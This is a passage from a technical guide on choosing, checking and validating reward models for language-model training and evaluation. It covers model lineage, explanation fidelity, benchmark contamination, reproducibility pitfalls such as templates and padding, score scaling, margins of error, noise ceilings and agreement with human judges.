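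Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to lineage, meaning the models from which the reward model and the policy descend. Here the lineages were closely related, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both come from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The team did not run PPO with reward models from more distant families such as Qwen, because those split text into tokens differently and are harder to combine with the policy.

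The evidence for a general rule about lineage is still limited, since it comes from three reward models and one starting policy. The experiment by Frick and colleagues did not find the same pattern. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is related to the policy, brought no improvement, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, brought the third-largest gain. That experiment used DPO on a fixed dataset, so lineage may matter mainly when the policy keeps producing new responses for the reward model to score.

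A reward model's lineage can also bias its scores. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and the reward models ranked responses from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models did. Using a Llama-based reward model to compare a Llama policy with a Qwen policy may therefore give the Llama policy a small unearned advantage.

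For training, the team advises copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. The user would train a new reward model with the same data and settings, but start from a model in the policy's lineage. The domain scores help the user choose the data. In the team's training runs, preference data from Skywork helped most with Focus and Safety, while Tulu's data helped most with Factuality. Combining the two datasets gave the best average score for every language model on which the team tried both.

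### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

Many newer reward models are generative, which means they write an explanation before giving a verdict. A user can therefore check whether the explanation makes sense and whether the verdict is right. Lai and colleagues began with two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train a policy from Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

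The explanations of the two reward models differed more than their verdicts. In one illustration from the paper, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The better response is kinder, but the reward model justifies choosing it by pointing to its bulleted list. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and they measure it in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair. For two of the benchmarks, it explains a verdict that it has been given. For HelpSteer3, a dataset with written comments from human annotators, it merges those comments.
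2. Gemini 3 Pro picks out the decisive points in the reference and checks whether the reward model's explanation mentions them.
3. The spurious correctness rate is the share of correct verdicts whose explanations fail this check. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the explanation pass.

On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had explanations that failed, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The team then trained policies with seven reward models and compared the results with the benchmark scores. Depending on the benchmark, the correlation with the policies' average performance was 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score.

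Much of this contrast depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the paper's figures are 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. RRM-32B was also the only one of the seven reward models that was neither a Qwen3 model nor trained from one. The policy was a Qwen3 model, so lineage might explain part of RRM-32B's failure. Checking explanations still predicted results better on all three benchmarks, and it identified the reward model that damaged its policy. But seven policies are too few to establish how large the advantage is.

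The references are another weak point, because a reward model can fail for giving a valid reason that differs from them. People also checked Gemini's comparisons of explanations in only 53 cases, although agreement in those cases was high (an F1 score of 0.90). Wang and colleagues started from human explanations instead of model-written references. They used GPT-5 to split annotators' explanations into separate points, then asked each of 19 language models for its five main reasons and counted how many of the human points it had found. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague remark could not earn credit several times.

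OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy in this test, but o3-mini found only about half as many of the reasons people gave. One prompt asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models preferred the correct response. o3 explained that the other response was too long and never named the product. o3-mini cited the better response's emoji and a heading about being under the limit, and it found none of the four reasons people gave. Even the best models found only about 40% of people's reasons, though people may also leave out good ones.

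A reward model's explanations can get worse while its accuracy improves. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of spurious correctness (correct verdicts with faulty explanations) also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if the explanation also passed a check, accuracy reached 76.3% and the spurious correctness rate fell to 29.2%. A policy trained with this second version averaged 61.7 on the team's tests, compared with 59.4 for a policy trained with the verdict-only version.

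This check isn't possible for reward models that output only a number. An explanation may also sound plausible but have had little influence on the verdict. Still, a user considering an LLM judge can apply the idea with little effort by reading a few dozen explanations of correct verdicts. If many of them praise formatting or length when the real difference is a factual error, the accuracy figure deserves less trust.

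### Drawing up a shortlist

The hypothetical research group from the previous section wants to compare methods A and B on general chat prompts. The closest public match is PPE's human-preference set, which contains human votes on pairs of answers from different language models. The overall RewardBench 2 score is less relevant because it includes mathematics and safety, which the group doesn't need.

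PPE also reports how well each reward model reproduces the human ranking of the 20 language models. This figure had almost no correlation with training results in the DPO experiment, but the group isn't training anything with the reward model, and its task is close to ranking whole systems. Athene-RM-8B agreed with only 64.6% of individual votes, yet its ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking. The group should not expect to do as well, since A and B are probably more alike than most of those 20 models. It also can't compare the 64.6% directly with its pass mark of 70%, because a majority of three judges is less noisy than a single vote.

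The group would benefit from keeping three or four candidates, because the most accurate reward model often isn't the one that works best in practice. It can ignore score differences within the margin of error and drop any candidate closely related to a model used in training A or B. If the group planned to train a policy, it would give more weight to each candidate's weakest domain and lineage. If it planned to use best-of-N sampling, it could follow the benchmark ranking more closely, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

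A place on the shortlist means only that a reward model is worth testing further. Benchmark accuracy doesn't show how the reward model will do on the group's own prompts, and it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which matters for training. A good test score also can't prove that a developer has removed a known bias. If a paper justifies its reward model only by its rank on RewardBench 2, readers have a reason to think the choice was sensible, but no evidence that the scores in that paper are right.

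## Checks on a downloaded reward model before reuse

A shortlisted reward model is usually a set of files on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, with a short description called a model card. Before paying for any labels, a researcher can check that these are the right files and that they work as their makers intended. The quickest checks require only reading. Rerunning a whole benchmark comes last because it is slow. *RewardBench* reports that this took about 12 hours per model.

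### The exact model and its target

A high score can mean a good response in one model and a bad response in another with almost the same name. For the Beaver models in *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers compare pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. The cost model gives the more harmful response the higher score, and a score above zero means the response is unsafe. Using it for best-of-N sampling without reversing the sign would select the response it scores as most harmful.

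The file names, beaver-7b-v1.0-reward and beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, differ only in the last word. PKU-Alignment's model cards, *Beaver's Reward Model* and *Beaver's Cost Model*, share most of their text. The reward model's card describes a model that helps Beaver become "more helpful", and the cost model's card describes one that helps it become "more safe and harmless". The cost model's card has no warning that a high score is bad, and the only hint is a sample score of −10.75 for a friendly greeting.

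A short name such as "Beaver-7B" can refer to several models. PKU-Alignment has released version 1.0 and 2.0 reward models, and its card for version 3.0 lists another reward model and another cost model. The files under a full name can also change. According to the commit history of *beaver-7b-v1.0-reward*, the team edited the configuration file five months after release and later converted the weights to another format. Hugging Face gives each change a commit hash, which researchers can record to identify exactly which files a study used.

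### Where the labels came from

The next check is whose preferences the model learned. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) lists the source of every label in the training data for the first Skywork reward models. Of the 81,973 preference pairs, people labeled 17%, GPT-4 labeled 10%, and the reward model ArmoRM labeled the other 73%. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* (2026) describes preference datasets more generally as often "synthetically labeled" or lacking strict quality control.

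A Skywork model therefore learned largely to predict ArmoRM's choices. Simulations that use ArmoRM as the gold standard, such as those by Razin and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues, would probably overstate its quality.

How developers filter their data also matters. For safety training, Liu, Zeng and colleagues used preference pairs built from prompts that try to trick a model into a harmful answer. Training on all of these pairs hurt the reward model's general performance, so they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of it already ranked correctly. The hardest cases may therefore be missing, which matters for a project on borderline refusals.

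### Overlap with test prompts

In October 2024, Skywork models held first and seventh place on RewardBench. While the Skywork developers were writing their report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of the models' training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation and has it generate the user's question. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them.

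Lambert's *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* includes the script that found the overlap between Skywork's training prompts and RewardBench. The script flags a training prompt if it shares a sequence of 7 to 13 words with a test prompt. It flagged 5,402 Skywork prompts, which matched 673 benchmark prompts, about 23% of RewardBench. Of those 673, 530 were in mathematics or programming. Some matches were long passages, but a seven-word match can be a stock phrase. The script compares only prompts, so a match doesn't show that the benchmark's responses or labels were in the training data.

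For the corrected version, v0.2, the developers removed the 4,957 flagged pairs that came from Magpie Ultra. They kept 445 flagged prompts scattered across the other sources, which they considered probably harmless. They then retrained both models with the same settings. Scores rose despite the removal, from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger model and from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller one. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference.

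Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's. The gains from retraining without those pairs are too small to tell whether this is right, because a change of set-up alone can move a score by as much. The retraining does show that the overlap hadn't visibly inflated the scores. Someone who only downloads a model usually can't retrain it this way, so a known overlap is a reason to give less weight to the benchmark score. Choosing a different model may not help, because the same script flagged 15,349 prompts in Preference 700K, a dataset used to train many other reward models.

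Researchers can run the script on their own test prompts. For example, the Skywork data include HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations. A group that also takes its test prompts from ShareGPT may be testing on training material. The script misses paraphrases, so newly written prompts are safer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that the contents of a fixed benchmark can enter training data over time, so even new prompts don't stay safe forever.

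If the developers haven't released their training data, users can only check indirectly whether a reward model trained on test questions. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, ran such a check on Skywork's second generation of reward models. In one part of the public test JudgeBench, all 154 questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not have made the right answers harder to recognize. The score of the model trained on the most data, 40 million pairs, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points. The extra loss, about a dozen questions, justifies suspicion but doesn't prove that the model had trained on JudgeBench.

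### Reproducing a published score

The same files can give different scores depending on the code that runs them. A chat template wraps each message in fixed text that marks who is speaking, and a tokenizer then splits the result into tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. Reward models usually take their score from the last token. The Beaver reward model's card lists the scores at all 28 tokens of a short greeting, and the last three are −5.97, −9.19 and −11.44. Code that stops one token early would raise the score by 2.25. A difference of that size between two responses means a 90% preference for the higher-scoring one.

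Many tokenizers also add a special token at the start of the text. Skywork removed this token from the template of its first models because users' code tended to add it twice. In the v0.2 model card, Skywork instead tells users to watch for a duplicate, so code written for one version can fail with the other. Skywork also warns there that the larger model performs much worse with the default setting for how the software computes attention.

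The quickest test is to reproduce a single published score. In the Hugging Face discussion *flash_attention_2*, the user sanderland had measured only 84.5% for the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B on a cleaned version of RewardBench, and asked its developer for some sample scores. The developer's score for the first response was 5.188, but sanderland got 4.235 for the same text. The developer traced the difference to code that was meant to remove a duplicate start token but deleted the start token even when there was only one. After the fix, the scores matched. A score of 4.235 looks normal, so the bug would have been hard to find without the developer's score for comparison.

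Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* shows how much the set-up can change a benchmark result. A user ran RewardBench's software with the Beaver cost model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, and varied only the batch size, the number of inputs the model processes at once. Batch size shouldn't affect accuracy, but accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of 1, 47.6% with 2 and 48.0% with 3.

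The RewardBench developers found several possible causes:

- **Padding.** Inputs in a batch differ in length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. It can then misjudge where the real text ends.
- **Truncation.** The software cuts off inputs that are too long, and with one model this removed the closing token from which the score should come.
- **Numerical precision.** Models often run with 16-bit numbers, and the rounding varies with the batch. Using 32-bit numbers helped but didn't remove the variation.
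- **Template.** The user had run the model with the wrong one.

They switched truncation off, moved the padding to the left of the text and repeated the test on 985 pairs with several batch sizes.

| Set-up | Accuracy across batch sizes | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong template, original padding and truncation | 43.1–47.7% | 4.6 points |
| Wrong template, new padding and truncation | 46.5–47.9% | 1.4 points |
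| Correct template, new padding and truncation | 45.2–46.1% | 0.9 points |

The correct template gave slightly lower accuracy than the wrong one, so researchers can't find the right set-up by choosing the one that scores best. They have to take it from the developer's instructions.

Interconnects concludes that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable for most results of this kind, so a reproduced benchmark score within about 3 points of the published one is good enough. The article also suggests that reward models with wider gaps between the scores of chosen and rejected responses are less sensitive to this noise. Its own figures don't clearly support this, since a strong model with an average gap of 2.6 varied by 1.1 points across batch sizes, and a weaker one with a gap of 0.8 varied by 1.0.

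A faster test for batch problems is to put five copies of the same response into one batch. A working model scored all five copies −1.1133. A DeBERTa-based model gave them five different scores between −1.98 and −2.74, without any error message.

Implicit reward models also need the correct reference model. *RewardBench* reports that using a similar but wrong reference model reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Leaving the reference model out lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points.

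### Accuracy far below 50%

Scores unrelated to the labels give an accuracy of about 50%, and with 2,000 pairs, chance moves that figure by only about 2 points in either direction. An accuracy of 25% therefore can't be noise. There are four likely explanations, and the results on different kinds of prompts help to tell them apart:

- **Reversed sign.** Higher scores mean worse responses. Every result is then a mirror image, so 75% becomes 25% and 60% becomes 40%.
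- **Different target.** The model scores something other than what the labels measure. Accuracy is low only where the two conflict.
- **Wrong template or token position.** The score may then depend on something irrelevant, such as how a response ends. The results follow no fixed pattern and may also be close to 50%.
- **Ties.** The usual accuracy formula counts equal scores as errors. In the discussion *Reward model returns 0 scores for all cases*, users report that a Skywork model gave every response a score of 0 when they ran it on several GPUs. Its accuracy would have been 0%.

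The Beaver reward model was trained for a different target from the one some benchmark sections measure. In the *RewardBench* results, it scores 81.8% on chat but only 29.4% on safety. It learned to reward helpfulness, and a detailed answer to a dangerous request is more helpful than a refusal, but the benchmark usually marks the refusal as better. The Beaver cost model scores 61.7% on chat and 81.8% on safety. Because it gives higher scores to more harmful answers, it should do badly on safety, so the benchmark's code probably reverses the sign of its scores.

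Liu, Yi and colleagues used GPT-4 to relabel and clean HH-RLHF, a popular collection of human preferences. On one of the cleaned helpfulness sets, with 2,245 pairs, "Beaver-7B" was only 25.4% accurate. They take such results as evidence that some reward models are unreliable. But they don't specify which Beaver model they used, and the obvious explanation for the low accuracy would be that it was a cost model.

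Their other figures suggest that it was the reward model. They list RewardBench accuracies for Beaver-7B of 87.4% on chat and 29.6% on safety, which are close to the reward model's published results and far from the cost model's. The cost model would get about 38% and 18% if its sign were not reversed, which doesn't fit either. If the same files produced both sets of figures, a model built to score helpfulness failed on helpfulness data.

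A reversed sign doesn't explain Beaver-7B's 25% accuracy on this helpfulness set. The model was 66% and 62% accurate on two other helpfulness sets from the same collection, and reversing its scores would lower those figures to 34% and 38%. The labels aren't backwards either, because the reward model Starling-34B reached 80% on the set where Beaver-7B got 25%. Two DPO-trained models also had their worst results on that set, at 35% and 40%. The set's format or responses may have caused problems for certain models or for the code that ran them. Until someone reruns the test with a known checkpoint and the correct template, the 25% is a poor estimate of how well Beaver-7B judges helpfulness.

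A researcher who gets such a result can first score one obvious pair, such as a correct, polite answer and a string of nonsense. If the nonsense scores higher, the sign or the set-up is probably wrong. Reading 20 of the misranked pairs will often show whether the model is scoring answers against a different target.

### Why raw scores can't be compared

Besides lacking a common zero point, reward models differ in how widely they spread their scores. The Skywork card for v0.2 shows both effects with a correct and an incorrect answer to an arithmetic problem about apples. The larger model scores them 0.56 and −8.5, and the smaller one 13.69 and −9.19. Both models come from the same team and training data and score the correct answer higher, but the gap is about 9 points for the larger model and 23 for the smaller one.

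In the discussion *Interpretation of scores*, sanderland found that the score gaps from the first version of the larger model were four to five times as wide as those from other reward models. In one RewardBench pair, the model scored the response labeled worse 30 points higher than the other, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means near-total certainty that it was the better response. The developers replied that they hadn't rescaled the scores and that the dataset or the loss function was probably responsible.

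Comparing raw scores from different reward models can lead to the wrong conclusion. When Liu, Yi and colleagues trained policies with four reward models, average reward during training was highest with Beaver-7B and lowest with Starling-7B, but the Beaver-7B policy turned out worst and the Starling-7B policy best. They attribute the mismatch to inaccurate reward models, but differences in scale could produce it even if all four were accurate.

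Scale also affects training. If one reward model's scores are spread four times as widely as another's, a KL penalty with the same β restrains the policy only a quarter as much. An experiment that swaps reward models but keeps β fixed therefore also changes the relative strength of the penalty, unless the code first rescales the scores.

Researchers can compare results across reward models by reporting how often each model scores method A's response higher than method B's for the same prompt. They can also score the same set of responses with every model, then subtract each model's average score and divide by its standard deviation. This puts the scores into similar units, although a gain of one standard deviation may not mean the same gain in quality for every model.

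### A record to publish with the results

A paper that reuses a reward model can document these checks in a short appendix. Suppose the invented group that wants to compare methods A and B chooses the smaller Skywork model. Its record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, with the commit hash |
| Target | General preference between chat responses; higher is better |
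| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Training labels | About 77,000 pairs: 71% labeled by ArmoRM, 18% by people, 11% by GPT-4 |
| Overlap | 445 training prompts flagged against RewardBench; the number flagged against the group's own 1,000 prompts |
| Set-up | Template, start token, maximum length, truncation, padding side, precision, batch size, attention setting and software versions |
| Reproduced scores | Published: 13.69 and −9.19 for the two sample answers, 93.1% on RewardBench; the group's own result next to each |
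| Score scale | Average and standard deviation on the group's test responses |
| Use in the paper | Comparing A and B on the same prompt; no role in training either method |

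## Measuring agreement with held-out human judgments

A reward model that reproduces its published scores may still disagree with people about the answers in a particular study. To check this, researchers have people judge held-out pairs of answers, which were not used to train or choose the reward model. They then measure how often the reward model prefers the answer people chose. The result depends on who the judges are, which pairs they see and how often they disagree with one another.

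### Collecting the judgments

The test pairs should resemble the pairs the study relies on. For the hypothetical group, that means using its own chat prompts and pairing one answer from method A with one from method B. Pairs from a public dataset would compare other models, whose answers may differ more obviously than those from A and B.

A team that trains its own reward model also has to keep the test prompts separate from the training prompts. Splitting the pairs at random isn't enough, because similar prompts from one person can end up in both sets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes splitting the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets. The researchers also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and used at most 200 from each customer.

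Judges shouldn't know which method produced which answer, so the group shuffles the answers and deletes giveaways such as a model's name. Frick and colleagues built their human-preference set from Chatbot Arena votes and balanced how often each model appeared. They also removed conversations that a moderation tool flagged as harmful, so accuracy on their set is no evidence of how well a reward model judges answers to harmful requests.

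The judges' instructions also affect which answer counts as better. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reward model that matched the training labels perfectly could still disagree with the judgments made in the final evaluation.

Judges should be able to call a tie. Suppose a group screens candidate reward models on 600 pairs of responses, with one judge per pair. The judges call 100 pairs a tie, and one candidate agrees with them on 350 of the other 500, or 70%. If the judges had to choose, they would pick at random on the 100 ties, and the candidate would match about 50 of those choices. Its accuracy would fall to about 67% (400 of 600), although the model had not changed. Frick and colleagues leave ties out of their accuracy figures. A report that does this should also give the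 number of ties.

Results by category can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to compare four training methods. To check the judge, experts marked 1,920 responses as better than, worse than or equivalent to a reference answer. The judge agreed with them on 98.4% of the safety items but only 84.8% of the items on proactivity (whether a refusal also offers a helpful alternative). The group needs a similar breakdown by type of prompt.

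### Judges whose labels were not used in training

A reward model may learn the tastes of the particular people who labeled its training data. To measure this, the InstructGPT team split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups, and tested them on the fifth, repeating the process so that each group was left out once. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy (± 0.4) and those of the left-out labelers with 69.6% (± 0.9). Accuracy fell by about 3 points, so most of what the models had learned carried over to new people.

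The team also hired separate labelers who produced no training data and took no screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time (± 1.3) compared with 72.6% (± 1.5) for the training labelers.

Both sets of labelers came from the same two suppliers, and the training labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. These tests therefore show that the results extend to new individuals from a similar pool, but they don't show whether the results extend to people in general. A group that downloads a reward model can easily find judges who had no part in its training, while a group that trains its own has to reserve some labelers for the test from the start.

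### The margin of error

An accuracy of 70% on 500 pairs is an estimate of how the reward model would do on unlimited pairs of the same kind. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of pairs) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.04

The candidate's accuracy is therefore 70%, plus or minus 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

| Pairs | Margin at 70% accuracy |
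|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.0 points |
| 200 | ± 6.4 points |
| 400 | ± 4.5 points |
| 500 | ± 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | ± 2.0 points |

The group's final check uses 400 pairs and a pass mark of 70%. A reward model whose true accuracy was 65% would pass about 2% of the time, one at exactly 70% would pass about half the time, and one at 75% would pass about 99% of the time.

The group's 10-point limit on favoritism is harder to test because it applies to the difference between pairs where people preferred A and pairs where they preferred B. With 200 pairs on each side, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so a reward model with a true imbalance of 15 points would still pass about one time in seven.

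The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Several pairs from one prompt usually aren't, because an error in how the reward model interprets the prompt may make it get all of them wrong. The InstructGPT team found that comparisons from the same ranking were so correlated that treating them as separate training examples caused overfitting. In a test, this correlation makes the calculated margin too small. If 500 pairs came from only 50 prompts, and results within a prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the true margin would be 6.7 points instead of 4.0. The group avoids this by using each prompt once. Researchers who need several pairs per prompt can use a bootstrap, which randomly resamples prompts, each with all its pairs, many times and measures how much the accuracy varies.

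When two candidates are tested on the same pairs, any difference in their accuracy comes from the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of the 500 pairs, and people side with the first on 57 and the second on 43. The first is then 2.8 percentage points more accurate, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 19% of the time if the two were equally good, so the group should keep both.

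### What 92 pairs can show

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

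Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Agreement was 68% among revised judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. The final test set contains only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differ by at least 2 points, and no proposal appears more than ten times. It has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

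The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, the interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%. Picking the best of many models also favors lucky ones. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would have averaged about 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned at greater length, but the difference is only about 11 pairs.

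The human figure is uncertain too. Each label came from one researcher, and Baig and colleagues compared it with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed those proposals with that person. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from different people. Seven pairs tied, which left 85 pairs and a margin of error of about 9 points. When they removed surplus pairs at random instead of by their fixed rule, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. They add in their blog post that a more typical measure, which uses only researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers 50 of the pairs.

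The gap between people and Fable 5 is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 13 if the two figures are independent. People probably did better, but the size of their lead is unclear. The margin is too narrow, because the same proposals recur and one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. A model could do well on TASTE largely by predicting that researcher's judgments.

Filtering out uncertain judgments also makes a test easier. The 77% applies to pairs a researcher had a strong opinion about, and agreement across all pairs would be much lower. If the group kept only the pairs its judges were confident about, it would learn little about the close calls, which could decide whether A or B wins.

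### Correcting for noisy labels

Some of the group's 150 mismatches may be the judges' mistakes. If two people agree on 73% of pairs, as InstructGPT's labelers did, a simple model gives an estimate of how many. Let e be the chance that a label is wrong. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

2e² − 2e + 0.27 = 0

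e = (1 − √0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.16

Each label is then wrong about 16% of the time, and a reward model that always picked the better answer would match only about 84% of the labels. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Now let a be the share of pairs on which the candidate picks the better answer. It matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.70

a = (0.70 − e) / (1 − 2e) ≈ 0.79

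The corrected accuracy is about 79%. The correction also widens the margin from 4 to 6 points, even if the 73% is exact.

A perfect reward model would agree with a person's judgments more often than a second person would, because the second person also makes mistakes. InstructGPT's reward models matched their training labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as those labelers matched one another, but the models may still have had room to improve.

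Real judgments rarely fit the assumptions exactly, for example because some pairs are much harder than others. In the extreme case, everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and picks at random on the other 54%. Two people would again agree 73% of the time, but the ceiling would also be 73%, because nobody can predict a random choice. The candidate's 70% would then mean it got about 93% of the clear pairs right. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between 73% and 84%, provided the judges' errors on each pair are independent.

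Mistakes that judges share are a more serious problem. If most judges wrongly favor longer answers, they will often agree with one another, and the formula will underestimate their error rate. If the reward model also favors longer answers, it will match their mistakes, and its corrected accuracy will be too high. A reward model that matched 90% of the labels would get a corrected accuracy of 109%, which is impossible and would show that the assumptions were wrong. Most violations of the assumptions don't produce an impossible result, so a paper should report the uncorrected accuracy first.

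Collecting several labels per pair reduces the need for a correction. Under the simple model, a majority of three is wrong about 7% of the time, and the same candidate would match about 75% of majority labels. Three labels per pair aren't enough to tell whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in hard pairs, because all three judges would agree on about 60% of pairs either way. With five labels, all five judges would agree on 42% of pairs if errors were spread evenly and on 49% in the extreme case above. The group could collect two more labels for each of its 400 pairs to see which figure is closer.

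### When disagreement is not noise

People can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60% of judges always prefer the brief answer and 40% always prefer the thorough one. Two judges picked at random agree 52% of the time, so the formula gives a label error rate of 40%, although nobody has made a mistake. A reward model that always favored brevity would match 60% of the labels and get a corrected accuracy of 100%, even though 40% of judges would disagree with all of its choices.

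Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and had a language model sort the reasons for disagreement.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty, or different ways of combining them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
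| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading or better information might resolve the misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, which together make up 32%. In the top two rows, which make up 44%, both researchers may have fully understood the proposal. Future evidence could settle some of the differences in expectations, but differences in what people value would remain. The shares come from ten researchers in one field, so they may not hold for chat answers.

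The group can show judges some of the same pairs again a week later to find out how much of the disagreement between judges is noise. If judges repeat their earlier choices 95% of the time but match one another only 73% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between them. Averaging more labels would then only show which view is more common.

To save money, the InstructGPT team collected only one labeler's judgment for most comparisons, and acknowledged that this hid where labelers disagreed. The team also questioned whether the average preference is always the right target. For example, when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the views of labelers from that group might deserve more weight. Researchers who suspect that groups of judges disagree can report accuracy separately for each group.

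### Cohen's kappa

As in Naboulsi's first citation check, raw agreement can look impressive merely because one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two judges each mark 90% of responses as safe and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.44. A judge that gives the same answer every time has a kappa of 0, however high its raw agreement. The 98.4% agreement on safety that Janiak and colleagues found is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

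Kappa adds little to raw agreement when preference pairs are in random order. Chance agreement is then 50%, so an accuracy of 70% always corresponds to a kappa of 0.40, and labelers who agree 73% of the time have a kappa of 0.46. Kappa also doesn't correct for shared biases, since it counts two judges who make the same mistake as agreeing.

### Why labels from another model don't count

An LLM judge could label all of the group's pairs for a few dollars. But the result would measure agreement with that judge, and models may agree with one another more than with people, as in Gehrmann's test on summaries. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to decide whether chatbots had refused to help with scientific misconduct. The two models agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses. Three people then labeled 1,000 of the responses.

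| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.942 |
| Pairs of people | 0.852–0.894 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and the human consensus | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.5 and the human consensus | 0.857 |

The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so checking one only against the other would have overstated its agreement with people. Both still matched the human consensus about as well as people matched one another, which supports using them for this task. Recognizing a refusal is fairly clear-cut, but human labels were still needed to establish that the models could do it. General chat preferences are less clear-cut, so the gap between the models' agreement with each other and their agreement with people could be larger there.

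Even when a reward model agrees very closely with another model's labels, its agreement with people can vary widely. In the benchmark RMB, people agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75% of the helpfulness pairs. A reward model that matched 90% of those labels could agree with people on anywhere from 65% to 85% of the pairs. The figure would be higher if more of its disagreements with GPT-4 were on pairs where people also disagreed with GPT-4. Frick and colleagues didn't use labels from models because they wanted to avoid introducing those models' biases.

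### Combining a few human ratings with many model ratings

Model ratings can still reduce the number of human ratings a study needs. Researchers often compare a model with people on a convenient sample, report high agreement, and then rely on the model alone. Kim (2026) objects in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that high agreement doesn't show that the model and the people are rating the same quality. Kim adds that agreement may vary by topic. The paper cites a study of empathic communication in which kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

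Kim's alternative keeps the human ratings in the final estimate:

1. The model rates all N items, and the researchers use its ratings to predict what people would say about each one.
2. People rate n items chosen at random.
3. The estimate is the average prediction for all N items, plus the average difference between the human rating and the prediction on the n items that people rated.

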